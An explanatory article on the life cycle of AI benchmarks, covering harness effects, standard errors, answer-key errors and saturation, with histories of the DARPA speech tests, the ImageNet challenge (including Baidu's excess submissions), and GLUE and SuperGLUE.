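# The life cycle of AI benchmarks, from launch to saturation and retirement

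## What a benchmark is and the stages it passes through

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems and track progress. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label, recordings to transcribe or faulty programs to repair. In *BetterBench*, an assessment of 24 benchmarks, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) draw on earlier work by Raji and colleagues to add that a community of researchers must adopt the tasks as a shared way of comparing methods. By that standard, a dataset with a scoring script becomes a benchmark only when other people use it.

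A new benchmark is usually hard for the best systems of its day. Within years, or more recently within months, the best systems score close to the maximum, or somebody finds that many of the tasks are faulty, and researchers move to a harder test. This pattern has repeated from the speech recognition competitions of the late 1980s to the coding tests of 2026.

### The parts of a benchmark

The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. In one question, someone who cannot find a spoon stirs a cup of coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink". The system has to decide whether "it" means the pen or the coffee, and the correct answer is the coffee. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the leading language models of January 2025 got this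 question wrong.

That question is one task. A few hundred like it make up a test set, which determines a system's score and should be absent from its training data. In a private test set, the makers withhold the questions or the answers from the public. The metric turns the system's answers into a number, most often accuracy, which is the share of questions answered correctly. Accuracy should be compared with the score from blind guessing. With two options, as here, guessing scores about 50%, so a system at 60% is only slightly better than chance.

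The harness is the software, prompts and tools through which the model runs. For the pen question, it presents the sentence, collects the reply and decides whether "B", "the coffee" or a paragraph that ends in "coffee" counts as correct. These choices can change the score a lot. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares ways of scoring one model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. A harness can let the model write an answer and then extract the letter, or it can read off the probability that the model assigns to each option. Reading off the probabilities gave a score of 75.8% with a suitable prompt, but the score fell almost to chance with a prompt format that did not fit the method.

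On longer tasks, such as repairing software, the harness does far more. It passes the model's commands to tools, handles errors, condenses the history when it gets too long and determines when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. That is a difference of 9.5 points, while papers routinely present gains of two to four points as advances. Scores also vary on plain question-and-answer tests. One model's score on the science test GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a report on work by the research organisation Epoch AI. A published score therefore reflects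 both the model and the harness, even when the announcement names only the model.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores. One benchmark may have several leaderboards with different set-ups. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected scores for 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that many leaderboards omit recent models. The human baseline is the score that a stated group of people reached on the same tasks. The group needs to be stated because, for example, first-year students and professors will get very different scores on a physics exam.

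### From launch to retirement

Reuel and colleagues divide the life of a benchmark into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement, which are the stages from the maker's point of view. For people who use the scores, the stages are launch, adoption, optimisation, saturation or the discovery of faults, and finally retirement, replacement or abandonment.

The best models should score poorly on a benchmark when it launches. According to Vendrow and colleagues, top scores usually start below 50%. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the first reported top score was 6.2%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%, and considers a benchmark already dead if the top model scores 80% on the first day.

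Most benchmarks fail at the adoption stage. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) gathered 3,765 language and vision benchmarks with at least one reported result in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. Only 51% had results from three or more dates. Benchmarks that big companies select are not always widely used either. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025 in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. Only one developer highlighted 63.2% of them, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Adoption is similarly limited in specialised fields. The 152 papers surveyed in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) used 401 benchmarks, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. *AISafetyBenchExplorer*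 (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, places seven in its "Popular" tier and lists 137 with stale code repositories.

Developers may not know whether anyone is using their benchmark. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One still could not tell after putting a benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presenting it at a conference.

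Once a benchmark catches on, developers have a reason to raise their scores on it. Baack and colleagues distinguish two forms of this optimisation. In the milder form, knowledge of the test's format shapes the training. In the more severe form, contamination, test questions, answers or close copies of them enter the training data. Goodhart's law applies to both, since a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Some optimisation is intended, because a benchmark is meant to direct research toward a task, and systems that learn the task have made progress. It becomes a problem when scores rise faster than the ability they are supposed to measure.

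Scores then level off, often around 90% to 95%, according to Vendrow and colleagues. Researchers attribute the remaining errors to bad questions and move on. They can also abandon a benchmark much earlier if someone checks the tasks and finds wrong answers or broken tests while scores are still low.

Reuel and colleagues describe an orderly procedure for the last stage: the makers announce the retirement, point users to alternatives, archive the data and code, and mark the benchmark as retired wherever its results appear. Users can also announce that they are dropping a benchmark. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI explains that it stopped reporting results on this set of software tasks because of contamination and faulty tests, and advises other developers to do the same. Another benchmark, called a successor, may be built or recommended to replace the old one. A benchmark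 can also be abandoned without any decision to retire it, when people stop reporting results. Li and colleagues point out that software libraries have version numbers and deprecation notices, but there is no comparable way to tell users that a benchmark is no longer useful.

Not every benchmark goes through all of these stages, or in this order. A test on which models already score 80% at launch starts near its end, and one that nobody adopts goes straight from launch to abandonment. Benchmarks with a run of results also follow different paths. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 score histories by shape and found that 460 grew fairly steadily, 378 plateaued early, and 241 stayed flat for a long stretch and then jumped.

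### How precise a score is

Whether two models "score the same" is partly a statistical question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that the makers could have asked. Another draw would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that accident. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, each marked right or wrong, it is

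SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that answers 80% of 500 questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, about 3.5 points, so the score is compatible with an underlying ability anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving that range takes four times as many questions.

Now suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 82%. If only these overall scores are available, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 2.5 points. B's lead is then 2 points, plus or minus 4.9, so A may well be the better model. A one-point lead is even weaker evidence that B is better. By this calculation, the test would need about 3,000 questions for a two-point lead to exceed the margin of error, and about 12,000 for a one-point lead.

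A question-by-question comparison works better because both models answered the same questions. If the sample happened to contain easy questions, they were easy for both models, so that luck cancels out. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, contribute nothing to the gap. If d is the share of questions that exactly one model got right and g is the gap between the scores, the standard error of the gap is √((d − g²)/n). The table shows this calculation for the same invented pair, A with 400 correct answers out of 500 and B with 410.

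| Overlap between the models' mistakes | Only B right | Only A right | B's lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 82 | 72 | 2 ± 4.9 points |
| Moderate | 45 | 35 | 2 ± 3.5 points |
| Very large | 15 | 5 | 2 ± 1.7 points |

The lead exceeds its margin of error only in the last row. The middle row is closest to ordinary practice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap, computed question by question, is about as large as that of a single score. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has stopped using, has 500 tasks, so at scores around 80%, a lead of one or two points will usually mean little if each model was run only once.

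Running a benchmark several times reduces part of the noise, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang calculates how large a gap between models must be to count as statistically significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when the models score near 50%. Using headline scores alone, the gap must be about 11 points. Comparing results question by question lowers this to 8, and averaging over many answers per question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repeated runs don't remove the noise from the makers' choice of questions, which matters to anyone interested in more than those 164 problems.

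The simple formula can also understate the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions at once. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. Many benchmarks come with no error estimate. Of the 24 that Reuel and colleagues examined, 14 came with no measure of statistical uncertainty and no repeated runs of the same model.

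### Wrong answer keys and the ceiling

The standard error accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for errors in the answer key, which push every good model's score in the same direction. Suppose the key is wrong for 6 questions on a 100-question test. A model that answers every question correctly scores 94%, which is the ceiling, the highest score a model can reach through correct answers alone. A model that scores 97% must have matched at least three of the wrong keys, through luck, a shared misconception or having seen the key, so it has not answered more questions correctly. A model that scores 92% after answering the six mis-keyed questions correctly is marked wrong on eight questions but made only two errors.

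Flawed questions are easy to find in real tests. In one item from SVAMP, a collection of arithmetic word problems, a person has 14 bags of cookies and the question is how many bags there were. The listed answer is 2. Vendrow and colleagues rechecked samples from fifteen older benchmarks. Of 300 SVAMP questions, they removed 27 as badly written and corrected the answers to 3 more. On SVAMP and three other benchmarks, the share of flawed questions was larger than the reported error rate of leading models. But models also made real mistakes, and on most of the cleaned sets no model of early 2025 reached 100%. Blaming the last few per cent of errors on the answer key had hidden these failures.

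Errors in a benchmark's answer key can account for a good part of its apparent difficulty, even when they don't change how models rank. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong, but correcting them left the ranking of models unchanged. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, accepting corrected labels alongside the original ones raised the best model's score on ImageNet-Hard from 42.5% to 53.0%.

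Analysts can adjust for a benchmark's error rate if they know it. Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks, rescales each benchmark's scores so that guessing counts as 0 and the highest attainable score counts as 1. The first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers. The highest attainable score on those tiers was therefore 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 0.70.

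### Human baseline, ceiling, saturation and stagnation

Announcements often fail to distinguish four conditions that need separate names. The three best models on an invented benchmark can illustrate them. The benchmark has 500 questions, a human baseline of 85%, and a ceiling of 94%.

| Top three scores | Condition |
|---|---|
| 90%, 84%, 78% | The best model has passed the human baseline; the test still ranks the models |
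| 94%, 88%, 82% | The best model has reached the ceiling; the test still ranks those below it |
| 93%, 93%, 92% | Saturation: the models are near the ceiling and cannot be told apart |
| 41%, 40%, 40% | Stagnation: the models cannot be told apart but are far below the ceiling |

Passing the human baseline doesn't show whether a benchmark is still useful. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because such scores are often missing or inconsistently measured. Saturation is not a defect in itself, since on a sound test it may mean that models have mastered the task. Stagnation can end when a new kind of model arrives, as it did on those benchmarks where scores stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

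In practice the last two conditions are hard to separate, because few benchmarks have a known ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in and accept that this blurs the distinction. For example, before anyone had counted the errors in FrontierMath's first version, three models scoring around 55% would have seemed to be stagnating with 45 points still to gain. Because of those errors, they would have been only two points from the ceiling.

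## Competitions with organisers: from DARPA speech tests to the last ImageNet challenge, 1987 to 2017

From the late 1980s to the 2010s, many important benchmarks were competitions. An organiser chose the task, kept the answers, fixed the scoring rule and set the date of each round. This format came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which had funded AI for decades without a reliable way to judge the results.

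### Why DARPA wanted scores

Senior academics interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study of language researchers, recall DARPA's "patient money", which came without required deliverables. Researchers gave small demonstrations, which their audience judged by how surprising they were. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of the field, describes programme managers who lacked the technical knowledge to assess the projects they funded. These managers judged projects by how confidently a grantee spoke and how the other grantees in the room reacted.

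Speech recognition was especially hard to fund. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and for most of the next fifteen years it received little money. When DARPA returned to the subject in 1985, the programme manager, Allen Sears, had a small budget and wanted to measure what it bought, so he proposed a competition. Each team would build a system to transcribe recordings it had not processed before, the team with the most accurate system would win the grant, and all teams would have to share their methods. DARPA named this the Common Task Framework, and detractors called such contests "bake-offs". One speech researcher complained that it was like being back in first grade, but the teams took part because money was scarce.

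### The speech test of March 1987

Pallett, in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, describes the first round. The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, acted as referee. BBN, a research company, wrote 2,200 sentences on managing naval resources, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. About half of the recordings were for training and the rest for testing. The Bureau picked 100 test recordings from ten speakers whose voices were new to the systems, and another 100 from four speakers whose voices the systems could learn beforehand. It sent them to BBN and Carnegie Mellon University in the last week of February, and the teams reported their results in March. The original plan was to use 1,200 recordings of each kind, but the computers were too slow. In a live trial alongside the main test, they processed only three to five sentences in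 half an hour.

Under the strict scoring rules, a sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none. Sentences the system failed to parse still counted in the total. The rules counted "HONG-KONG" as one word and "BERING STRAIT" as two.

The answers were less secret than in later competitions. Both teams had the text of all 2,200 sentences, including those in the test, and some of their systems used grammars fitted to that list. Each team also scored its own output. The rules prohibited tuning a system through repeated runs on the test recordings, but allowed teams to reuse them to compare different methods. Pallett recognised that reuse on this scale "constitutes training on test material" and limited the recordings' future value. One remedy was to reserve test material for later rounds. DARPA scheduled four more rounds by the end of 1989.

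A statistical system from BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon. The test sets had only about 830 words each, so the lead could easily have been luck. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error would be about two points either way, and more if errors cluster within sentences. But five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach won decisively. Linguists had dismissed that approach as "dumb engineering", according to Koch and Peterson, and years of argument had not settled the matter. Scoring by word count was crude because it treated trivial and crucial words alike, but it gave researchers a result that both camps had to answer.

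*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) attributes the spread of the framework to DARPA's authority and money. Other fields soon held competitions without DARPA, and companies began to sponsor them. Looser benchmarks appeared at the same time. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. These datasets had no competition rounds or referee, so nobody could check how often researchers had consulted the test data.

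### From PASCAL VOC to ImageNet

In computer vision, the model for yearly competitions was PASCAL VOC, in which systems had to recognise 20 kinds of object, such as cats, bottles and buses. Its organisers published the test images, kept the labels and scored the teams' predictions. They ran it from 2005 to 2012. A competition of this kind ends when its organisers decide not to hold another round, whatever the scores are at that point. By 2012 researchers could also enter the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a competition with 1,000 categories in which the PASCAL VOC organisers had been partners since 2010.

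The challenge drew on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Deng and colleagues introduced in 2009. Its categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, with "whippet" below "dog". The organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), reports that ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

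ImageNet's makers collected images by entering the name of each category into several search engines. Each search returned at most about a thousand pictures, so they also added broader terms to the queries ("whippet dog") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to check the pictures. Each worker saw a set of pictures with a definition and marked the ones that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, with more votes for difficult categories. A picture of a Burmese cat might need five votes, far more than a picture for the general category "cat".

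This procedure had a weakness that took years to become apparent. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the workers confirmed or rejected a single proposed label, without being asked what else was in the picture or which of the 1,000 categories fitted it best. When the organisers inspected 1,500 of the challenge's test images, they found only five wrong labels, an accuracy of 99.7%.

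### Top-5 error and the result of 2012

Each team in the ImageNet challenge received about 1.2 million labelled images for training and 50,000 more for checking its work (the validation set). The test set had 150,000 images in the first year and 100,000 after that. The organisers published the test labels for 2010 but kept all later ones secret. Teams usually had about four months to upload their predictions for the test images. Publishing the labels would have made it too easy for teams to tune their systems to the test set, and running every team's software on unpublished images was impractical at that scale.

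Labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much, so each picture had one label. A picture with the label "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a system had no way of knowing which of them to name. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses. If d_ij is 0 when guess j for image i matches the label and 1 when it does not, the top-5 error over N images is

error = (1/N) Σ_i min_j d_ij

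Top-5 error counts a picture as an error only if all five guesses are wrong. The organisers also tried top-1 error, which allows one guess, and a measure that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a ship. All three measures ranked the teams in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

| Year | Winner | Winner's top-5 error | Runner-up's top-5 error |
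|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 7.3% |

These figures, from Russakovsky and colleagues, cover systems that used only the training images provided. Some categories changed in 2011 and 2012, so comparisons with the first two years are approximate. The test set stayed the same from 2012 to 2014.

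AlexNet, the winner in 2012, was a neural network with 60 million parameters that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had trained on graphics processors. It beat the next team by 9.8 points, four times the improvement in the winning score between 2010 and 2011. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that most machine learning researchers had considered such networks computationally impractical, and that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun later identified the result as the catalyst of the deep learning revolution. Hinton was not a neutral judge, but the other teams' entries support the claim. Most entries in 2013 used the same type of network, and by 2014 almost all did. Participation also grew, from 21 teams in the first three years combined to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014.

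The winner's lead shrank to 0.6 points. This was still a real difference on a test set of 100,000 images, where a 6.7% error rate has a standard error of only about 0.08 points. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives later winning error rates of 3.57% for ResNet in 2015 and 2.25% for SENet in 2017.

### Where the human score came from

The same textbook gives a trained human's error rate as about 5%, a figure based on one person's results, and describes ResNet as the first system to beat that rate.

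For their 2014 paper, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. Untrained people did badly, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the organisers relied on two annotators who practised first. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at roughly one a minute. This annotator's error rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The second practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's rate on that sample.

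The human baseline depended on who the annotator was and how much they had practised. More than a third of the first annotator's errors came from confusing similar animals, which the organisers had made harder in 2012 by replacing 90 categories with dog breeds. Another quarter came from overlooking the right category. The two annotators also tended to fail on different images. Of the 204 images that both labelled, they were both wrong on 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%.

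The 5.1% figure is also subject to sampling error. With 1,500 images, its 95% interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. In the first half of 2015, before ResNet, The Register (2015) listed error rates of 4.94% for Microsoft, 4.8% for Google and 4.58% for Baidu, the Chinese search company. All three are below 5.1% but inside that interval, so they don't establish that a machine had overtaken even this one annotator. ResNet's 3.57% falls below the interval.

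### Baidu's extra submissions

After each year's challenge, the organisers kept their scoring server open so researchers could keep testing new systems against the secret labels. Each team could submit twice a week. The organisers wrote in their 2014 paper that they had never had a problem with abuse.

ImageNet (2015) reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The submission limit would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 of them within five days in March. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to submit to the server or enter the challenge for 12 months.

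Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised to the organisers for what he called a mistake. Baidu then investigated and found that a team leader had instructed junior engineers to exceed the limit, the South China Morning Post reported. The company dismissed Wu, who told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

The team never saw the secret labels, but every score reveals a little information about them. The organisers described two ways to exploit this. A team can submit many slightly different versions of a system and report the one that happens to do best. It can also use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further, which is what the validation set is for.

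The first route can yield a small advantage, which mattered in 2015, when Baidu led Google by 0.22 points. At an error rate of 4.6% on 100,000 images, the standard error is about 0.07 points. If 200 equally good systems made independent errors, the luckiest would typically beat the average by about 0.18 points. Luck alone would have gained Baidu's team less than that, because versions of a single system make mostly the same mistakes. The benefit of the second route is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the developers do with each score.

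A person can raise their score on a hidden test using only the scores of earlier submissions. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone who has never read them submits 200 lists of random answers. About half the lists will score above 50%, and reversing every answer in the lists that scored below 50% puts those above it too. The lists are then right about 51.3% of the time on average. Taking the majority answer to each question across all 200 lists gives a score of about 64%, with no knowledge of the subject. Ten lists would give only about 53%, which is why organisers limit submissions. The trick works much less well with 1,000 categories and 100,000 images, and the organisers did not accuse Baidu of using it. But any developer who keeps only the changes that raise a test score is doing a milder version of the same thing. The system gradually fits the particular test images,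 so its score overstates how well it would do on others. This is called overfitting to the test set, and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

### The end of the challenge in 2017

The organisers held the last challenge in 2017. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives saturation as the reason, saying that the classification contest had essentially served its purpose with the winning error below 2.5%. The winning error rate of 2.25% was less than half that of the better human annotator, and new methods had little room left to stand out.

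The organisers had been adding harder tasks for years. In 2011 they began asking systems to draw a box around the object, and in 2013 to find every object from a list of 200 kinds. The 2015 programme added trial contests on video and on recognising scenes. In their 2014 paper, Russakovsky and colleagues proposed that systems should next mark the exact pixels belonging to each object, and pointed to COCO, a newer dataset that already supported this. They also expected collections to become too large for anyone to label in advance. People would then have to check a system's answers after it gave them, and could measure only the share that were right, since nobody could count the objects it had missed.

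### ImageNet after the competition

Researchers kept using the ImageNet dataset after the competition ended. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes ImageNet accuracy as still the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition. Researchers now usually report top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images. The labels of those images have always been public, so developers can test against them any number of times without submitting results to a server.

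After years of repeated testing, scores might have reflected little more than familiarity with the same images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues tested this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could and ran existing models on the new images. If repeated testing had inflated the scores, the later models' scores should have dropped most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from.

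Accuracy dropped significantly on the new images, but the order of the models stayed almost exactly the same. Later, more accurate models lost less than earlier ones, so each point gained on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. This is good evidence that the progress was real and that repeated testing was not the main cause of the drop. It also fits the observation in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that benchmarks have worked even though everyone can download the test sets. But a model's score on the old images was a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones, even when the new ones were collected in nearly the same way.

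Some of the drop may be due to faulty labels in the 2019 ImageNet test set. Volkov and colleagues looked at images on which two very different models gave the same answer. The shared answer was wrong 4.7% of the time on the original ImageNet, with corrected labels, and contradicted the label 11.2% of the time on the 2019 set. From the difference, they estimate that at least 436 of the 2019 set's 10,000 images are mislabelled. The estimate assumes that the models are equally reliable on both sets, so it would be too high if the new images are harder.

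For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the validation set and compared models' progress under the original and new labels. Gains under the original labels still came with gains under the new ones, but the correlation had weakened over time. When the researchers scored the original labels against the new ones, as if they were a model's answers, some recent models scored higher. The original labels could therefore no longer be used reliably to distinguish better answers from worse ones. The researchers concluded that the original labels were nearing the end of their usefulness, but that the images, with new labels, could serve for the foreseeable future.

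*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, by Northcutt and colleagues, reports an average error rate of 3.3%. This is a minimum, because people checked only the labels that an algorithm had flagged as probably wrong, and any errors it missed went uncounted. The ranking of models held after the labels were corrected, as it had with the new images of 2019.

Volkov and colleagues used trained annotators to recheck the entire validation set and found many more errors. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. In 3.8% of the images there was no object from any of the 1,000 categories, and in a further 8.3% the original label was not among the correct ones. A third of the images had more than one correct label. Some of the mistakes would be hard for almost anyone to spot. One picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a nearly identical snake,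 which the annotators identified by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Such mistakes help explain why the organisers found only five errors in 1,500 images.

With the new labels, EVA-02 and EffNet-L2 stayed first and second among the ten models compared, while EffNetV2 fell from third to fifth and DINOv3 from fifth to seventh. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gained 5.1 points, and EVA-02, which had been trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained 0.05. The published figures imply that EVA-02 gave the original, wrong label for at least 1,370 of the 4,150 images that show an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories but were labelled as another. With that many categories to choose from, this can't be chance. The training images went through the same labelling process as the validation images, so the model had probably learned some of the labellers' mistakes.

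## GLUE and SuperGLUE: replacement by the same authors, 2018 to 2021

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) appeared in April 2018 as a test of how well AI systems understand English. Like the ImageNet challenge, it had a scoring server and kept some of its answers secret, but researchers could submit a system to its leaderboard at any time instead of in yearly rounds. Thirteen months later, its makers launched a harder successor, SuperGLUE. Models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE too, about a year and a half after its launch.

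### Nine tasks and one score

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) assembled nine tasks from datasets that language researchers already used. In one task, a system judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in another, whether a film review is positive or negative. In three more, it compares the meanings of two texts. The other four are forms of natural language inference, in which the system decides what one sentence, the premise, implies about another, the hypothesis.

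The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". The hypothesis "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, so its label is "neutral".

The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores, so WNLI, with 146 test questions, counts as much as a task with 391,000. WNLI turns puzzles about what a pronoun refers to into inference questions.

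GLUE's makers had reasons to think it would stay hard for a while. Some tasks had hundreds of thousands of training examples, but WNLI had only 634. A system that learned each task from scratch would do badly on the small ones, so developers would need systems that could apply knowledge learned elsewhere. The best system the makers tried scored 70.0. On WNLI, none of their systems beat the 65.1% that comes from always giving the more frequent answer.

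Wang and colleagues also wrote a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples that tested particular difficulties, such as double negation. This set did not count toward the GLUE score. On a scale where uninformed guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100, their best system scored 28, while six language researchers averaged 80 on a sample of the examples. Wang and colleagues concluded that solving GLUE was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods".

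### Passing the human baseline on GLUE

The methods changed within months. OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT learned first from large amounts of unlabelled text and then from the examples for each task, a step called fine-tuning. GLUE's makers had wanted to reward this kind of transfer. *BERT* (2018) gives GLUE leaderboard scores of 72.8 for GPT and 80.5 for BERT.

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
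| April 2018 | Best system at launch | 70.0 |
| 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| 24 May 2019 | MT-DNN, earlier version | 83.9 |
| May 2019 | Human baseline | 87.1 |
| 6 June 2019 | MT-DNN, new version | 87.6 |
| July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |

For GLUE's first year, nobody knew how well people would do on all nine tasks. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured this with online crowdworkers. Each worker read short instructions, practised on 20 examples, and had to get at least 65% of them right to continue. Five workers then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test examples per task (145 for WNLI), and the majority label counted as the human answer. The average human score was 87.1, only 3.2 points above the best model.

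Microsoft's MT-DNN closed that gap within two weeks. Microsoft attributes the final gain mainly to WNLI, on which earlier versions had been stuck at 65.1%. Its researchers recast the task as comparing the pronoun's meaning with that of each noun it might refer to, and the score rose to 89.0%. GLUE weights all tasks equally, so those 23.9 points added 2.7 to the average. Without them, MT-DNN would have scored about 84.9, below the human baseline. WNLI has 146 questions, so its margin of error is about 5 points either way, or 0.6 points on the GLUE average. MT-DNN led the human baseline by 0.5 points, so chance on this one task could account for the lead.

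### Choosing harder tasks for SuperGLUE

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the launch of SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, to May 2019, when the best GLUE score was still below the human baseline. All six GLUE authors worked on it, along with Yada Pruksachatkun and Nikita Nangia. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) write that GLUE was "no longer a suitable metric" for progress toward its own goals. They left the GLUE leaderboard open, and developers kept submitting to it.

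SuperGLUE's makers asked other researchers to propose tasks and received about 30 proposals. A task had to be solvable by most college-educated English speakers and have public training data and an automatic scoring method. The makers tried the remaining candidates with both BERT and people, then dropped any that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT. This left few tasks to choose from. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman, who helped make both benchmarks, and Dahl (2021) recall that BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of workers on most of the submitted tasks.

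The final selection for SuperGLUE had eight tasks, including the two hardest from GLUE. In COPA, one of the new tasks, the system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and has to choose whether the cause was the sun rising or the grass being cut. Three of the eight tasks had fewer than 600 training examples. Like ImageNet's organisers, SuperGLUE's makers limited submissions, allowing each user two a day and six a month.

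A version of BERT with extra training on related datasets scored 71.5, compared with a human baseline of 89.8. The largest gap was on the pronoun puzzles, where people scored 100% and BERT scored 64.3%, slightly worse than always giving the more frequent answer. Wang and colleagues expected the gaps to be hard to close.

Two companies passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE at almost the same time, and accounts differ on which was first. Endicott reports in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test* that a Google system called T5 + Meena reached 90.2 on 5 January 2021, a day before Microsoft's DeBERTa reached 90.3. But according to a note on the paper *DeBERTa* (2020), the model first passed the baseline in December. The 90.3 came from several copies of DeBERTa working together, while a single copy scored 89.9, a tenth of a point above the human baseline.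 DeBERTa also led the GLUE leaderboard, with 90.8.

Bowman told VentureBeat that there was no reason to believe SuperGLUE could detect further progress beyond a small remaining margin, and that no successor was coming soon. Developers turned to MMLU, a test by other authors.

### What the human baselines measured

Microsoft wrote that its DeBERTa model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. Part of the reason is that a model can exceed the human score averaged across tasks while still doing worse than people on some of them. MT-DNN did so on WNLI, where it scored 89.0% against 95.9% for people.

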